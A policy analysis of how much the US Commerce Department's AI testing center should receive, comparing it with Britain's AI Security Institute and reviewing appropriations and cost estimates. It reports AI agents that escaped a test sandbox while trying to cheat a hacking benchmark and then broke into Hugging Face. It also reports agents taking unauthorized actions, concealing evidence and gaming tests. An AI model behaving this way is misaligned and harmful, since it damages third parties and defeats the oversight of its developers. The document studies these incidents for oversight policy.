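### Mythos and GPT-5.5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but withheld it from the public, fearing that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also new that spring, was another large step up in hacking ability.

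IFP says the federal government was largely unprepared, despite more than a year of warnings. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs into an impromptu meeting. Weeks later the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend power grids and other vital systems, still had no access to Mythos.

IFP wants a larger center, but even on IFP's account, a lack of testing was only part of the problem. If officials had heard warnings for a year, either they had too few experts to explain the warnings, as IFP believes, or they did not act on them. More laboratory staff would help mainly with the shortage of experts. They would not on their own have given the cybersecurity agency access to Mythos.

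Others measured the new models quickly. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos, and it published findings six days after the model was announced. On May 11 researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions published ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a real vulnerability into a working attack. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of them, GPT-5.5 on 120 and the older GPT-5.4 on 54 (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). The other combinations of model and scaffold each succeeded on fewer than 15.

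So about a month after Mythos appeared, a university-led group could show how sharp the jump was. To prepare, the government needed to know sooner, which requires early access to models or good forecasts. The British institute has data for such forecasts. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), Britain's AI minister, told Parliament that the length of hacking tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, or roughly a fivefold increase each year. But the institute published this finding in May, after Mythos, and most of the newest models were well above the trend. An official who had extended the trend would have expected a big jump but still underestimated its size.

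Early access has since improved. On May 5 the Commerce center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release (Burg, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models*). Access to more models is of little use without people to test them, which is probably the best argument for more funding from this episode.

### The attack on Hugging Face

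On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had caused a security breach at the model-hosting company Hugging Face (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). OpenAI had been testing the models on ExploitGym with their safeguards switched off. While looking for a way to cheat on the test, the models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

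Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI's models also compromised login credentials on four other platforms. At least a week passed between the first signs of trouble and when OpenAI realized its models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

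Representative Jay Obernolte of California, who sponsors a bill to write CAISI, the Commerce Department's center, into law, raised the attack at a House hearing the next day. He said it "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

A larger center probably would not have prevented the attack, which began in a company's internal test. Hugging Face, a private firm, detected the intrusion. Narayan told Parliament that existing security practices and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented" this and several similar incidents over the summer.

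Public laboratories can have this kind of accident too, and one of those incidents happened at the British institute. On August 4 it revealed that agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unauthorized actions during hacking tests, both involving real outside accounts and services, as Representative Greg Casar of Texas noted in a letter to OpenAI. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. It halted the work, investigated and published the results.

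The aftermath at OpenAI makes a better case for a public body. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states the terms unusually openly. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned to stay two, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI could remove almost any nonpublic information from the report, but METR said nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise.

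METR also acknowledged a conflict of interest. It depends on good relations with AI companies, and it said that not wanting to discourage them from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. It stands by its conclusions, which were unflattering. METR found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, while earlier accounts had suggested one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

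Legislators had trouble getting more information from OpenAI. Casar asked the company for the agents' logs and did not get them. In a second letter, Casar called the company's reply "insufficient" and noted that it had pointed to the METR and Redwood assessments, among other documents. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri accused OpenAI of leaving important details out of its technical report, according to CyberScoop. IAPS, a Washington think tank, wrote soon after the attack in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that what policymakers learn "depends on voluntary disclosure".

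A public investigator with a legal right of access would not need a company's invitation to return. The Commerce Department's center has no such right, and a larger budget would not give it one.

### Britain's institute

The British institute is the closest thing to a test of paying a government laboratory to do this work. As of June 2026 it had £66 million a year (about $88 million), more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. By comparison, the Commerce center received $10 million for 2026. In October the British government announced another £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

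The AI Security Institute uses the money for research as well as testing. It recently estimated that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trail the best closed models in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models through most of 2025. It also published a study in *Science* on how chatbots change people's political opinions. In a written answer from June, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) called the institute's study of attacks on AI agents the largest to date.

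The institute's tests have led companies to change their products. It told The New York Times that it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. In May its testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Xander Davies, who leads the testers, says the institute reports such problems to the developer, which tries to fix them and reports back. Safeguards have improved. By December 2025 the testers needed longer than before to find a general-purpose jailbreak, though every system they tested still had some weakness (CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*). It is hard to know how much of the improvement is due to the institute, because the companies have their own safety teams.

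The institute's influence on the government is easier to see. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted a letter from the institute when he called for a G20 agreement on human control of AI. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI abilities could outrun people's ability to control them. It also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

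The institute still depends on the companies' goodwill. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not learn how developers train the top models, but the institute's website described "privileged access to their development approaches". These accounts may refer to different companies or different levels of detail.

An American center with the British institute's budget might do worse. The institute has long-term funding commitments and, since July 2026, a place in the prime minister's office, while the Commerce center depends on annual appropriations and has had trouble keeping a leader. One lasted four days in April 2026 and the next resigned in July. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained about the departures in a letter to the commerce secretary and asked why the center had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

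Leading developers may also be more comfortable showing their weaknesses to British officials than to their own governments, because most are in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. But the US government has more legal power over American developers and larger security agencies to draw on.

The public-good argument also implies that if Britain publishes reliable tests of the same models, the United States can use them for free and spend less on its own. But the British institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

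### Private testers

Critics of a larger center can point out that companies and nonprofits already do much of this work, often faster. IFP itself concedes this for tests of general ability. In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, METR published a report on the risk that AI agents inside the leading companies would act against their users' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and much confidential information, which few governments have had. METR documented 44 incidents, including escapes from test environments and attempts to hide the evidence.

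Supporters reply that a private tester sees only what a company agrees to show it. METR wants much more access than OpenAI gave it. For serious incidents, it wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for causes. A government body without legal powers would also have to ask for this access, so for now its advantage over a private tester is smaller than supporters suggest.

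Government testers can also work quickly, as the British institute showed with Mythos. Britain funds a public institute while trying to develop a private industry that checks AI systems, a policy Narayan described to the Commons in an exchange published by Westminster Brief.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, instead concluded from the attack that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and he called for open collaboration and "broad access to AI for every defender". A public laboratory could contribute to that, but so could anyone else who publishes research.

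### Regulation and capture

A testing center may turn into a regulator. Once the government knows that a model can do something dangerous, officials will be tempted to block it, and companies may stop volunteering their models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CyberScoop reported that five senators later called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and said it had been too passive about the attack on Hugging Face.

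The British institute has not become a regulator in its first three years. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer from April, says that the institute's job is to build up evidence and that the government prefers to regulate most AI systems at the point of use. But pressure for stronger legal powers is growing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report from November, called the institute's work "invaluable" but listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and to restrict or halt their release. Parliament could give these powers to a separate body and leave the institute as a tester, though companies might still hesitate to hand over evidence that the other body could use against them.

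The opposite danger is that large firms capture the center. The center needs their models and wants to hire their staff, who may hope to return to those firms. Several of the British institute's leaders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. The ties are closer elsewhere in the British government. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons letter to Narayan. The government has also announced £100 million for Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is to get up to £200 million in credits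 for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

None of this is evidence that the institute has softened a finding. Two protections are selling shares, as Hogarth did, and publishing results so that outsiders can check them. The British record on openness is mixed. In a January answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), the government declined to say which companies had let the institute test their latest models before release. The Commons Business and Trade Committee once complained of waiting almost two months for a reply to its request to meet the institute. Private evaluators are no safer from capture, given METR's free credits and its concern about future invitations.

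### Grants to universities

Grants may buy more research for the money. The British institute's Challenge Fund offers £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That is enough for at least 25 projects. The institute's Alignment Project funds research on keeping AI systems controllable, with grants of up to £1 million and, for some researchers, cloud computing. IFP estimates that one technical employee at the Commerce center would cost about $350,000 a year, including overhead, which is more than the largest Challenge Fund grant (about $267,000).

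This comparison covers only prices and leaves out results. A grant may cover only part of a project, and a good government employee may run tests that no university could. ExploitGym shows both what universities can do and where they need help. It is a hard test that separated the best models from the rest, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped run it on their own models. Outside researchers usually have no right to test unreleased models and no access to classified information. They also need to publish to advance their careers, which helps when the work is meant to be public but is a problem for a test whose questions should stay secret. A research group may also have little interest in repeating the same test on every new model for five years.

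A grant is probably better value than a government laboratory when the work needs neither secrets nor unreleased models. Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley both signed the April letter asking for more money for NIST, so at least some universities do not regard the center as a rival (NIST also gives grants). IFP's plan would have the center spend only a tenth as much on outside contracts and grants as on staff and overhead. That looks low, given how much of the research IFP thinks outsiders can do.

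## What Congress has appropriated since 2024

The Commerce center received about $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. That is enough for about 28 technical employees at IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year each. Presidents Biden and Trump both asked Congress for more AI funding at NIST, but neither increase had become law as of December 5, 2026.

| Fiscal year | Commerce center | NIST's wider AI budget |
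|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $10 million | Congress funds the center for the first time |
| 2025 | about $10 million | Biden asks for $47.7 million more for AI; Congress holds laboratory funding flat |
| 2026 | "up to" $10 million | Trump asks for no increases at NIST; Congress directs "no less than" $55 million to AI |
| 2027 | undecided on December 5, 2026; Trump asks for about $27 million | Trump asks for $73 million, including the center's share |

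These sums do not include a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for computer projects.

In March 2024, Biden requested an extra $47.7 million for NIST's AI program in the agency's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024). The increase would have nearly doubled the program, which ended up with $51.0 million that year. But Congress never passed an ordinary spending bill for 2025. In March 2025, almost halfway through the fiscal year, it put the government on a stopgap for the remaining months, and NIST's laboratory programs got $857.2 million, the same as in 2024. The stopgap raised funding for two Justice Department accounts, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), but not for NIST's laboratories. Because most other proposed increases failed in the same way, the outcome is weak evidence of what Congress thought of the center.

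For 2026, Congress rather than the administration favored higher funding. The Trump administration proposed cutting NIST's laboratory programs to $707.2 million, and NIST's budget submission (NIST, 2025) requested no increases. Congress appropriated $843.9 million for the programs and added instructions about AI.

### Floors and ceilings

In the explanatory statement for the 2026 act, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement science and "up to $10,000,000" on expanding that work through the center, according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service. The $10 million appears to be part of the $55 million.

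Under the "no less than" instruction, NIST could not cut AI spending below $55 million to pay for another program. The "up to" instruction limited the center's funding but did not guarantee it any. NIST could have followed both instructions by spending $55 million on other AI research and nothing on the center. It could not have given the center $15 million, even by cutting other AI work, without going back to the appropriations committees.

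Congress set a minimum for AI research at NIST in 2026 but let the administration decide how much of it went to the center, up to $10 million. Advocates who say Congress "gave" the center $10 million overstate how secure that money is. NIST seems to have aimed to give the center the full amount, and it put the AI program as a whole at $56.0 million, just above the minimum.

An agency can also set aside the minimum Congress requires and still be slow to use it. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows that the AI program committed only $38.2 million of its $51.0 million in 2025, or about 75 percent. NIST carried the rest forward and planned to commit $70.0 million in 2026. The uncommitted money is a fair reason to question why the program needs a larger budget. The late stopgap may explain part of the delay, and staffing may explain another part, since the program had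 81 positions in 2025 but only the equivalent of 67 full-time employees. A larger appropriation would not fix either problem.

### Earmarks and the NIST total

On paper, NIST's total appropriation rose by almost 60 percent in 2026, from $1,157.0 million to $1,847.1 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee presented the money as a way to keep the United States ahead in fields such as quantum science and AI. In *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, a post for the advocacy group ARI, MacKenzie welcomed a "major increase in appropriations" for the agency.

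Almost all of the increase went to earmarks, which fund projects that individual members of Congress requested. The projects for 2026 included a center for bioprocessing equipment at Kansas State University, a biomedical training center at Hood College and a "bio-design" hub at the Maryland Institute College of Art, according to Strategic Partnerships, a consultancy. The money passes through NIST's budget, but NIST scientists cannot use it for their research.

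The table, in millions of dollars, uses figures that Gates and Szakal presented in March and June 2026.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST total | 1,460.0 | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |
| Earmarks | 303.0 | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Total without earmarks | 1,157.0 | 1,157.0 | 1,183.9 | 854.0 | 1,025.2 |
| Laboratory programs | 857.2 | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |

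The total rose by $690 million from 2025 to 2026. Earmarks rose from zero to $663.2 million, and money for repairing and maintaining NIST's buildings rose by $40.2 million. Funding for the laboratory programs, which pay for the research, fell by $13.3 million, or about 1.5 percent.

Measuring from 2025 exaggerates the increase further. That year's stopgap dropped the previous year's earmarks, as the Congressional Research Service explained, so NIST's total fell by $303 million without any cut to the laboratories. Earmarks returned in 2026 at more than twice their 2024 level and about 66 times the most that NIST could spend on the center. *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026), a budget tracker from the American Institute of Physics, leaves earmarks out of its charts unless it notes otherwise, because Congress has put so many in NIST's budget.

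The agency's AI budget grew by $5 million, or about 10 percent, while its laboratory programs as a whole shrank. MacKenzie had reason to celebrate, but the increase was much smaller than the headline suggested.

### The request for 2027

In April 2026 the Trump administration requested $73.0 million for AI at NIST, an increase of $17.0 million. Of the increase, $0.947 million would cover the rising costs of existing work, according to the House Science Committee's July briefing paper. The other $16.053 million would expand the center and is the only program increase in NIST's request.

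The formal submission puts the center's existing budget at $11 million and its new total at $27 million. In June, however, Gates and Szakal showed a slide on which the center grew from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. The difference probably comes from counting the cost adjustment twice. If the center's 2026 budget was the full $10 million that Congress allowed, then, in millions of dollars,

10.000 + 0.947 + 16.053 = 27.000.

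On this reading, the slide counts the cost adjustment twice, once in the "existing" $11 million and again in the full $17.0 million increase for AI, and so gets $28 million. Including the adjustment in the base would also explain how the center could have $11 million under a ceiling of $10 million. This is only a reconstruction, and it oddly requires the center to receive the cost adjustment for the whole AI program, although it has less than a fifth of the program's money. Either way, $27 million is the better figure, because it is the one in the formal request.

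The request contains a second sum of $11 million, which is the part of the increase for rapid testing of new American and foreign models to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. Another $5 million is for research and publishing evaluations.

Under the request, NIST would spend about $5.1 million of the increase on pay and benefits, mostly for 34 new positions. Another $3.0 million would go to research contracts, $2.1 million to other services from outside the government, $1.9 million to communications and utilities, and $1.8 million to equipment. Grants would get only $0.8 million, about 5 percent of the increase, so the request would do little for university researchers.

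NIST also set targets for publishing evaluation reports. With the increase, it expects to publish 8 in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029. Without it, NIST expects to publish 4 in 2027 and 5 a year from 2029. In 2027, about $16 million would therefore produce four more reports, at $4 million each. That is a crude way to judge the request, because some of the money would pay for lasting equipment and for tests whose results stay private. The number of reports also doesn't measure their quality, and the center could reach the target by publishing shorter ones. The target assumes that the center will be allowed to publish, which was in doubt by June.

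Cuts elsewhere in NIST would exceed the center's increase. Funding for quantum science would fall from $90.0 million in 2026 to $62.0 million, the same as in 2025. Funding for biotechnology would fall from $57.4 million in 2026 to $38.0 million, below its 2025 level of $41.1 million. Fundamental and applied metrology, the research behind NIST's basic measurements, would lose $48.6 million, three times the center's increase.

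Some of these cuts might affect the center's work. It tests models for biological and hacking risks, and NIST's biotechnology and cybersecurity programs employ specialists in related fields. The request would not remove any positions from those programs, but it would reduce contracts, grants, supplies and equipment in biotechnology. The biotechnology experts might therefore still be available to the center but have less money for experiments.

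Earmarks distort the picture here too, this time by making the cut look larger. Under the administration's proposal, NIST's total would fall by 54 percent with earmarks included and 28 percent without them. Ending the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, the program for smaller manufacturers, accounts for more than half of the 28 percent cut. The laboratory programs would lose 13.6 percent, which is still a large cut for one year.

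### Who asked for more money

The administration justified the center's funding increase mainly as a way to compete with other countries. Its stated aims were faster innovation, wider use of American AI abroad and "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". It included testing for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological threats as part of that effort.

The coalition that ARI organized in April 2026 made a similar case to House appropriators. Its letter, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), called full funding for NIST's work on AI innovation, interpretability, testing, security and evaluation critical to keeping "the United States' edge" in the technology. It asked Congress to maintain and increase the existing amounts, which it listed as $1.85 billion for NIST, $55 million for AI and $10 million for the center. But more than a third of the $1.85 billion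 was earmarks, so maintaining that total would not by itself protect any AI research jobs, and the $55 million floor for AI is a much better figure to defend.

Both arguments may have been chosen to appeal to a Republican Congress. A group worried about dangerous models and an administration worried about Chinese models can ask for the same funding, though that could change if they disagree about what the center should test.

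Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also said the center would benefit from more resources, FedScoop reported. He was speaking at the July hearing where Representative Obernolte cited the attack on Hugging Face.

### The House and Senate bills

The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill for 2027 by 32 votes to 28 on May 13, 2026 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give NIST $1,299.8 million, far more than Trump requested. Once again, the difference is outside the laboratories. The committee restored the manufacturing program and added $274.6 million in earmarks, but its bill has $725.4 million for the laboratory programs, slightly less than the $729.2 million requested. The committee's Democrats pointed out that this was $119 million below the 2026 level.

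The slide with the House figures has no separate line for AI or the center. If the House amount became law and NIST still expanded the center to $27 million, the other laboratory programs would have to absorb all of the administration's proposed cuts and almost $4 million more. University research would fare worse under the same bill, which would cut the National Science Foundation by 20 percent, according to the *FY2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) from COSSA, a group that represents social scientists.

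The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its bill on November 12, six months after the House committee's vote and more than a month into the fiscal year. The committee evidently meant to act sooner, because the text is still dated June, with the day left blank. It is marked as a draft for the committee's use in preparing for a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it.

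The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST to support fields including AI, quantum science, and advanced manufacturing, but gives no figure for the center. In the opening of the explanatory statement, the committee also supports research in AI and other "strategic fields" at NIST and two other science agencies, on the grounds that it makes the country more competitive. Both passages express support for AI research, but neither requires NIST to spend a particular amount on AI or limits what the center can receive.

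The Senate's $1.1 billion is also hard to compare with the other totals because the summary does not separate out earmarks. NIST would get roughly 7 percent less than in 2026 if the figure excludes them, and the cut to its own programs would be deeper if the figure includes them.

The Senate bills keep most civilian research accounts close to their 2026 levels, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, a November 19 analysis by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group. The bills also add requirements for agencies to report on their spending plans, partly because members of Congress have complained that agencies delay, redirect or fail to spend money. These requirements could matter to the center almost as much as a larger sum, because so much of the AI program's 2025 money was left at the end of that year.

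### The stopgap to December 11

On November 19, the House and Senate were still negotiating a full-year appropriations act, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation. As of December 5, 2026, the continuing resolution had six days left.

At last year's rate of $10 million, the center would have about $2 million for the 72 days from October 1 to December 11, plus anything it carried over. At the requested $27 million, it would have had about $5.3 million. The shortfall is small by federal standards, but NIST cannot safely offer permanent jobs based on an increase that Congress may not approve.

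Congress can pass the full-year bill, extend the stopgap or let the money lapse, which would halt most of the work it pays for. If the full-year bill passes, the center's budget will depend more on a sentence or two in the final explanatory statement than on NIST's total. "Up to $27 million" would allow the expansion but leave the decision to the administration, while "no less than $27 million" would make the center the only part of NIST's AI program with its own protected budget. If Congress passes another full-year stopgap, as it did for 2025, the center will probably get about $10 million for a fourth year.

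## How much such a laboratory would cost, and other sources of money

Ten million dollars a year covers little of the work that the AI Action Plan recommends for the Commerce center. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that all of it would cost $84 million a year, and that a limited center would cost $26 million, close to the $27 million the administration requested for 2027.

With $26 million, the center could run its core tests on new American and foreign models, write basic standards and do some research into how other countries use AI. It could not hold hackathons or work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and it would have little time to advise intelligence agencies on what to look for abroad. With $84 million, it could do all of this and test models more thoroughly and more often. It could also help set up a clearinghouse through which banks, utilities and other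 operators of vital systems would warn one another about attacks that use AI.

IFP talked to people at leading evaluation organizations and compared its figures with staffing at similar bodies, including the British institute. But IFP also wants the center to grow, so its estimate is worth checking. The $84 million would pay for a long list of recommendations from the Action Plan. IFP acknowledges that these are not legally binding, and Congress might reasonably decide to skip some of them.

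### Rebuilding the $84 million

IFP estimates that each employee would cost about $350,000. It starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the general federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs. That multiplier is close to NIST's own ratio of internal spending to salaries. Dividing the cost of each of IFP's four "workstreams" by $350,000 shows roughly how many staff it has in mind.

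| Workstream | Cost ($ millions) | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 | 10 |
| Developing tests and standards | 24.6 | 70 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | 13.7 | 39 |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | 10.2 | 29 |
| Total | 52.0 | about 149 |

The other $32 million is for support staff, overhead, outside contracts and computing. IFP budgets for one support employee per 6 to 10 technical employees and adds 10 percent for overhead. It then adds 10 percent of that subtotal for contracts and grants, and 8 percent for computing. With one support employee for every ten technical ones, and everyone at the same $350,000, the total in millions of dollars is

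(52.0 + 5.2) × 1.10 × 1.18 = 74.2.

With one for every six, it is $78.7 million. Neither figure equals $84 million, so the last column below shows how much support staff would have to cost to make up the difference.

| $ millions | 1 support per 10 technical | 1 support per 6 technical | Support needed to reach $84 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four workstreams | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Support staff | 5.2 | 8.7 | 12.7 |
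| Overhead (10%) | 5.7 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Contracts and grants (10%) | 6.3 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Computing (8%) | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Total (before rounding) | 74.2 | 78.7 | 84.0 |

Support costs of $12.7 million would pay for about 36 support staff, or one for every four technical employees, bringing the center to about 185 people. IFP may have counted more managers than its ratios imply, or included other costs. It also calls the 10 percent for overhead a "salary buffer". If that means 10 percent of salaries alone, rather than of the full $350,000, the totals would fall by about another $3 million.

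A gap of $5 million to $10 million is acceptable in a plan this rough. Working backward from $26 million with the same method gives a limited center of about 57 people, about 50 of them technical.

IFP's budget per person is close to the amount in NIST's 2027 request. NIST requested $16.1 million for 34 new positions at the center, or about $472,000 each, while IFP's $84 million for 185 people comes to about $454,000 each. But the two would divide the money differently. The new NIST positions have an average salary of about $146,000, and once all were filled for a full year, pay and benefits would take about 42 percent of the increase. With benefits at the same rate, pay and benefits would take about 59 percent of IFP's budget. IFP may therefore have allowed too little for equipment, outside services and computing.

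### Computing and the life of a test

Computing would get about $5.7 million of the $84 million, which is plenty for tests that limit how much a model can read and write. On CTF-Archive, the set of 285 hacking puzzles, the center allows each model one million weighted tokens per puzzle. If a developer charged $25 per million weighted tokens, one pass through the benchmark would cost at most about $7,100, and $5.7 million would pay for 800 passes.

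The cost rises when evaluators try to find the most a model can do, which IFP wants the center to attempt. If they raised the limit 100-fold and the model used it all, one pass would cost about $710,000, and the whole computing budget would pay for eight.

METR received about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, which was unusually demanding work. If three investigators worked for two months, their time would cost $175,000 at IFP's rate, less than half the value of the computing. IFP's full computing budget would cover about 14 such investigations a year, and a limited center's would cover about four.

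Spending only 8 percent of staff and overhead on computing looks low for a laboratory that expects to test AI agents on long tasks, even though accident investigations differ from routine tests and companies may give the center free access, as OpenAI did for METR. If the share were 30 percent, the center would cost almost $100 million. The British institute avoids much of this problem because it has priority access to public computers.

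IFP also seems optimistic about how long tests last. It expects that, once built, they "can run for many years before needing major updates", which would free the people who wrote them for other work. But the center's mathematics tests no longer separate the best models, and it recently had to change its hacking tests after finding that models cheated. Developing tests and standards is already the largest of the four workstreams. If the tests become outdated in a year or two, the 70 people assigned to it will be busy replacing them.

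These corrections would raise the total, but Congress could lower it by giving the center less to do. Developing and running tests accounts for $38.3 million of the $52 million. A center that did only that would cost about $62 million using IFP's proportions, though it would depend on others to get its findings into international standards and to companies.

### The comparison with Britain

IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on an AI testing center if it spent the same share of its government budget as Britain does. The British institute gets about $88 million, so this implies that the US government's budget is nearly ten times Britain's. Federal spending is roughly $7 trillion a year, only about four times total British public spending of roughly £1.3 trillion, which would put the American equivalent nearer $350 million. The result depends heavily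 on how the British budget is measured. IFP may have used a narrower measure, which is defensible because the British total includes schools and police that American states and cities mostly pay for.

Both figures show that Britain gives this work a higher priority relative to its means, but they are not a good guide to what an American center needs. Testing GPT-5.5 for hacking ability takes about the same work in Washington as in London, and a country with four times the budget does not have four times as many models to test. Comparing the absolute budgets is more useful. The British institute tests models and funds outside research for about the same amount as IFP's $84 million, so that figure is a realistic price for an institution of that kind.

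IFP's other comparisons mostly show that the government could afford it. The sum is about the price of one F-35 fighter, or a little under an hour of the Pentagon's budget. The government could also afford many programs that Congress declines to fund.

### Other federal money

The center has already received one large sum from outside its appropriation, a $10 million award from the Technology Modernization Fund in July 2024. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages property and purchasing for the government, houses the fund and announced the award in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). The money was for building evaluation tools, testing models and safeguards, writing guidance and doing technical research, so that agencies could check AI systems before using them. IFP notes that this purpose is narrower than the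 center's current mandate.

IFP calls the money a loan, while GSA called it an "investment" and gave no repayment terms. Representative Haley Stevens of Michigan called it a "one-time grant" in FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. She welcomed it but said AI safety needed "consistent and sufficient appropriations". She and Representative Obernolte had asked for another $10 million for the center in the previous budget round but did not get it.

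The loan makes the center's recent budget look steadier than it is. IFP spreads the $10 million over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, which brings the center's budget for 2026 to about $15 million. Unless some of the loan is left over, the center now has about a third less to spend than it had last year, even though Congress has not cut its appropriation. (NIST's accounts for 2025 show a $4.3 million transfer from GSA for "IT modernization". It may be part of the loan, but NIST listed it under basic measurement research and not under AI.)

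NIST could also move money from its other research, but it has less to move than IFP's figures suggest. IFP describes NIST's research account as about $1.1 billion, roughly 70 percent of it flexible. Earmarks made up about a third of the account in 2026, and the request for 2027, which has none, is $729.2 million. Pay and benefits would take about $461 million of this, according to the agency's tables, leaving about $268 million for everything else, including equipment, contracts and grants. Raising the center's budget from $27 million to $84 million would take about a fifth of that. The other laboratories would lose this money on top of the cuts they already face under the request.

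The rest of NIST's AI program is a more natural source of money, because IFP thinks much of the AI work of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory now overlaps with the center's. Under the request, the rest of the program would get only $46 million. Moving all of it to the center would raise the center's budget to $73 million and leave NIST with no other AI program. NIST would also have to notify Congress of a large shift of money, and Congress's 2026 instructions capped the center at $10 million.

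IFP also suggests using the Commerce Department's Nonrecurring Expenses Fund, which collects money that the department's agencies did not commit before their authority to do so expired. IFP thinks the fund could speed up the center's expansion or support it until appropriations are large enough. But the U.S. Code's *Department of Commerce Nonrecurring Expenses Fund* (2019) limits the money to modernizing information and business technology and improving facilities that the department needs to operate. The White House budget office must approve each use, and the department must give the appropriations committees at least 15 days' notice.

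Testers' salaries do not seem to fit that description. Servers or a secure computer room might, since the fund is already paying $16.5 million toward a test site for advanced communications, according to *Nonrecurring Expenses Fund*, a page on OpenOMB, a website that tracks how the budget office releases money. The fund had $112.0 million available in fiscal year 2026, and the department had assigned all but $1.24 million of it to named projects, none of them labeled as AI testing. The two largest were new business software and the relocation and upgrade of a Census processing center. Congress had also moved $44 million from the fund to NOAA, the weather and oceans agency.

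The department also cannot count on the same amount every year. The fund took in $99.7 million in 2026, all of it from the Census Bureau, while OpenOMB lists $173.5 million for an earlier period, apparently 2025. The fund depends on leftover money, and the Department of Commerce's *DM FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested no new money for it.

Other federal agencies could pay the center for work under the Economy Act. The Defense Department, for example, could pay it to test a model the department was thinking of using. The buyer must have its own money for the purpose and pays only what the work costs, so the center could not build up a surplus for its own research. NIST already gets similar outside money from the Justice Department, which sends it $1.5 million a year for an office that works on law enforcement standards. The center could also borrow staff from other agencies.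 IFP considers all of this a stopgap that would not pay for even a limited center.

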